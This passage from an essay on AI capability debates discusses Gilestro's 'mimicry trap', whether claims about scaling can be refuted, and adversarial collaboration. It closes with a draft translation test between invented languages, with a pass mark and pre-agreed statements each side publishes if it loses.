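Gilestro's clearest example of a double standard is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues of how people and models judge the credibility of news sources. Six models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while non-experts did no better than chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless described the models' performance as an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on associations between words. The models may well work that way, and that would be a good reason to test them on sources that experts have not rated. But it doesn't show that they are worse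 at the task than the non-experts.

### One word, several meanings

Some disputes continue because the two sides define a capability differently, even though they accept the same results. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that models often do nearly as well as people at choosing the best explanation for the events in a story, but deny that this is reasoning. In their view, the models reproduce patterns from text in which people reasoned, without representing meaning or truth and without checking an explanation against the world. Someone who uses "reasoning" to mean reliable success on new problems could accept the same scores and conclude that the models do reason.

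Words such as "understanding" and "learning" cause the same trouble. Bender and Koller hold that understanding requires a link between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate, while the Fields medallists were concerned with insight that people can share. Kallini and Potts point out that language models have no built-in threshold for having learned a language. They prefer to treat learning as a matter of degree, which is sensible but makes it hard to say whether a model has learned an impossible language.

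Part of this disagreement is testable. Floridi and colleagues describe an ongoing debate about whether models only reproduce surface patterns or also form some implicit model of the world. Researchers can look for such a world model, and they have found a representation of the board in a network that had learned Othello. Other parts are harder to test. Floridi and colleagues say that language models don't check their answers against reality unless developers connect them to other systems, and that this exception "only proves the point". If they mean that the combined system deserves the credit, the claim is clear, and researchers would need to specify whether they are testing the model alone or with its tools.

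### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Gilestro argues that no evidence could count against some scepticism about AI. He calls this the mimicry trap. When a machine does something that would count as evidence of an ability in a human, a person already committed to the view that machines can't have that ability redescribes it as imitation. They would do the same with any other evidence.

To find out whether a sceptic is in this position, he suggests a question. Suppose models go on improving until they match or exceed human experts on new tasks of many kinds. At what point would the sceptic concede that this is no longer mimicry? He sets three conditions on the answer:

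1. It must be operational, meaning that someone could run the test and measure the outcome. "Solves 90 of 100 new problems" qualifies, but "shows genuine understanding" does not.
2. It must apply equally to humans. A person or an animal who met the same standard would get the same credit.
3. The sceptic must fix it in advance and promise to change the verdict if a system meets it.

One of Gilestro's historical examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems many white readers refused to believe were hers. In 1772, eighteen prominent men questioned her and signed a statement that she had written the poems. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". The examination could settle who wrote the poems, but Jefferson named nothing that would have changed his mind about whether she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that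 he is comparing only the form of the arguments, not the wrongs involved.

Gilestro makes the same charge against Floridi's earlier work, which defines intelligence as requiring meaning and describes language models as handling only the form of text. Given those two premises, the models lack intelligence whatever they do. Gilestro says he would withdraw the charge if Floridi or a defender specified what evidence would show that a model handles meaning.

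The Winograd challenge met most of these conditions. It was operational, its designers said that people who passed it would be thinking, and they published it years before any system succeeded. But they did not clearly promise, as the third condition requires, to credit a passing system with common sense.

### What sceptics can reply

Some sceptical claims are about what meaning or language is, rather than how a system will perform. A philosopher may hold that nothing can mean what people mean without a body, or that using language means taking part in promises and apologies. Gilestro accepts that people can hold such views, or careful doubts about whether a model's words connect to the world, without falling into the trap. Someone with such a view doesn't have to set a pass mark, but they can't use the view to predict that a system will fail at a task that needs no body and no promises.

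Equal treatment also allows for different tests. No child has read trillions of words, so an examiner has good reason to search a model's training data for the answers without checking everything a child has read. Mossel's demand that companies open their training data is a precaution of this kind. Gilestro's second condition should therefore apply to the standard of success, while the precautions can differ.

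The third condition is too strict if it rules out every later objection. Before Pfungst's experiments, nobody could have listed tiny head movements among the ways a horse might appear to add. Sceptics can still reasonably point out a flaw that nobody foresaw, provided they can demonstrate it, for example by writing a short program that uses the flaw to pass the test. If they can't demonstrate it, their opponents have no reason to set the result aside.

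Gilestro's question is also rather easy to answer. Many sceptics would concede if machines beat experts at nearly everything, but they could still be right about today's machines. Asking what result from next year's models would change their minds would reveal more.

### The same question for believers in scale

Strong believers in scaling should also have to say what result would count against their view. The scaling hypothesis is the view that larger models, more data and more computing power will be enough to produce general intelligence, without a fundamentally new design. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin objected that predictions of unspecified "emergent" abilities are almost impossible to contradict. The hypothesis as a whole has a similar weakness. If a model fails a test, a believer can say that a larger one will pass. If that one fails too, the believer can suggest that the data were poor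 or the prompt was wrong. Unless believers say how much scale is enough, their theory is as hard to refute as a claim about "real understanding" that specifies no test.

Some claims about scale are precise enough to test. Researchers can use results from small models to predict how well a larger one will guess the next word, then measure whether they were right. But these predictions don't cover which capabilities the larger model will have.

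A testable version would specify a task, an amount of computing power and a date. A believer could say, for example, that a model of the present design, trained with ten times as much computing power as any existing one, will pass a particular test by the end of 2028. Keeping the design fixed matters because developers usually change the data and training methods as they make models larger, and those changes might explain a pass. If the model fails, the believer should accept that ten times the computing power was not enough, though a hundred times still might be.

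### What an agreement would need

Psychologists who disagree sometimes design an experiment together, which they call adversarial collaboration. A marker for AI would need the same approach.

Both sides would have to build the test together. Each would look for flaws that might favour the other, so doubts about word association or the choice of languages would come up in time to fix the test. In the dispute over impossible languages, Chomsky's defenders could have chosen the languages, and both sides could have agreed on whether speed or the final score mattered and how large a gap would count.

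Each side would also register a numerical prediction where neither could alter it. The predictions have to differ, because if a sceptic and a believer both expect a system to pass, a pass gives neither a reason to change their mind.

A neutral judge would keep the questions secret, run the test and settle arguments about its rules. The judge should not work for an AI company or have a reputation that depends on the outcome.

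Finally, each side would write down the sentence it will publish if it loses. This is the hardest part to obtain. A refusal suggests either that the person doesn't trust the test, in which case they can say what is wrong with it, or that they never thought the question depended on results.

### A draft marker

The following test measures a narrow capability, learning unfamiliar rules from a written description and applying them to new cases. It adapts a task from *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), in which models translate between two invented languages. In one example, the ending -qw marks the past in language A and the future in language B, so a system that copies endings will get the tense wrong. Language B describes a grandfather by repeating the word for "before" once for each generation, so John's grandfather is "he-before-before-John".

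**Task.** A program invents new languages with random words and produces 100 pairs of translation problems. The two problems in a pair are identical except for one line of the grammar, which changes the correct translation. For example, if *vqyq* means "wave", the pair might ask for "Tom waved" twice:

| Line in the grammar | Correct translation |
|---|---|
| The ending -jx marks the past. | Tom vqyqjx |
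| The ending -qw marks the past. | Tom vqyqqw |

The system earns a point only if it gets both right, so a system that ignores the changed line earns nothing. The worked examples go back at most two generations in a family, while some problems go back eight. The program computes the correct answers, so the marking is not open to dispute.

**Controls.** Both sides sign these terms before the test:

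- The developer gives the judge a fixed version of the model, and only then does the judge generate the languages.
- The model gets one attempt at each problem. It may write out steps, but it may not run code or search the web.
- The believer chooses the prompt beforehand, using practice languages, and so can't blame the wording later.
- Each side writes simple programs that try to pass by copying from the examples. If any of them earns more than 20 points, the two sides redesign the test.
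- Fifty adults each try 20 of the pairs on paper, with plenty of time. If they average below 90%, the two sides make the problems easier.
- After the test, an objection counts only if the objector can write a simple program that exploits the flaw and passes.

If the controls lead to a redesign, the judge generates new languages for the model's test.

**Pass mark.** The sceptic registers a prediction of 50 points or fewer, and the believer predicts at least 90.

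| Points out of 100 | What the two sides have agreed to publish |
|---|---|
| 90 or more | The sceptic: "This system has a general method for applying written rules of this kind. Pattern prediction does not explain its success." |
| 51 to 89 | Neither side concedes. |
| 50 or fewer | The believer: "This system does not have this capability. Neither the prompt nor a flaw in the test explains its failure." |

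Luck is unlikely to decide the result, because a system that can solve 95% of such pairs would reach 90 points about 99% of the time, while one that can solve 80% would do so less than 1% of the time.

The strongest models of late 2026 might pass easily, given how well GPT-5.4 did with scrambled alphabets. A sceptic who expects this should not sign, but should add rules until she expects the model to fail, while checking that ordinary adults can still manage them. If she can't find any such rules, she and the believer probably agree about this capability and disagree about something else. Floridi and colleagues, for instance, could publish the sceptic's sentence without giving up their view of meaning and truth, because the sentence mentions neither.

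A separate comparison would test whether the system applies the rules as people do. Half the languages would place the verb's ending by phrase and half by counting words, as in Hunter's objection. The judge would lengthen the sentences until the system got about 80% right, to leave enough errors to compare, and would then set 400 problems of each kind. A large group of adults would try the same kinds of problem.

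Suppose people score 20 percentage points lower on problems that require counting than on problems that don't. If the system's scores on the two kinds differ by less than 5 points, both sides would agree that its route is probably not the human one. With 400 problems of each kind, chance would seldom shift that difference by more than about 6 points. If people instead find both kinds equally easy, this comparison can't distinguish the routes, and the two sides would need another. Neither result would change the verdict on whether the system has the capability.

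This comparison would not settle Chomsky's claim, which is about how children pick up a first language from the speech around them. An adult who reads a page of grammar and applies it with a pencil is doing something different.
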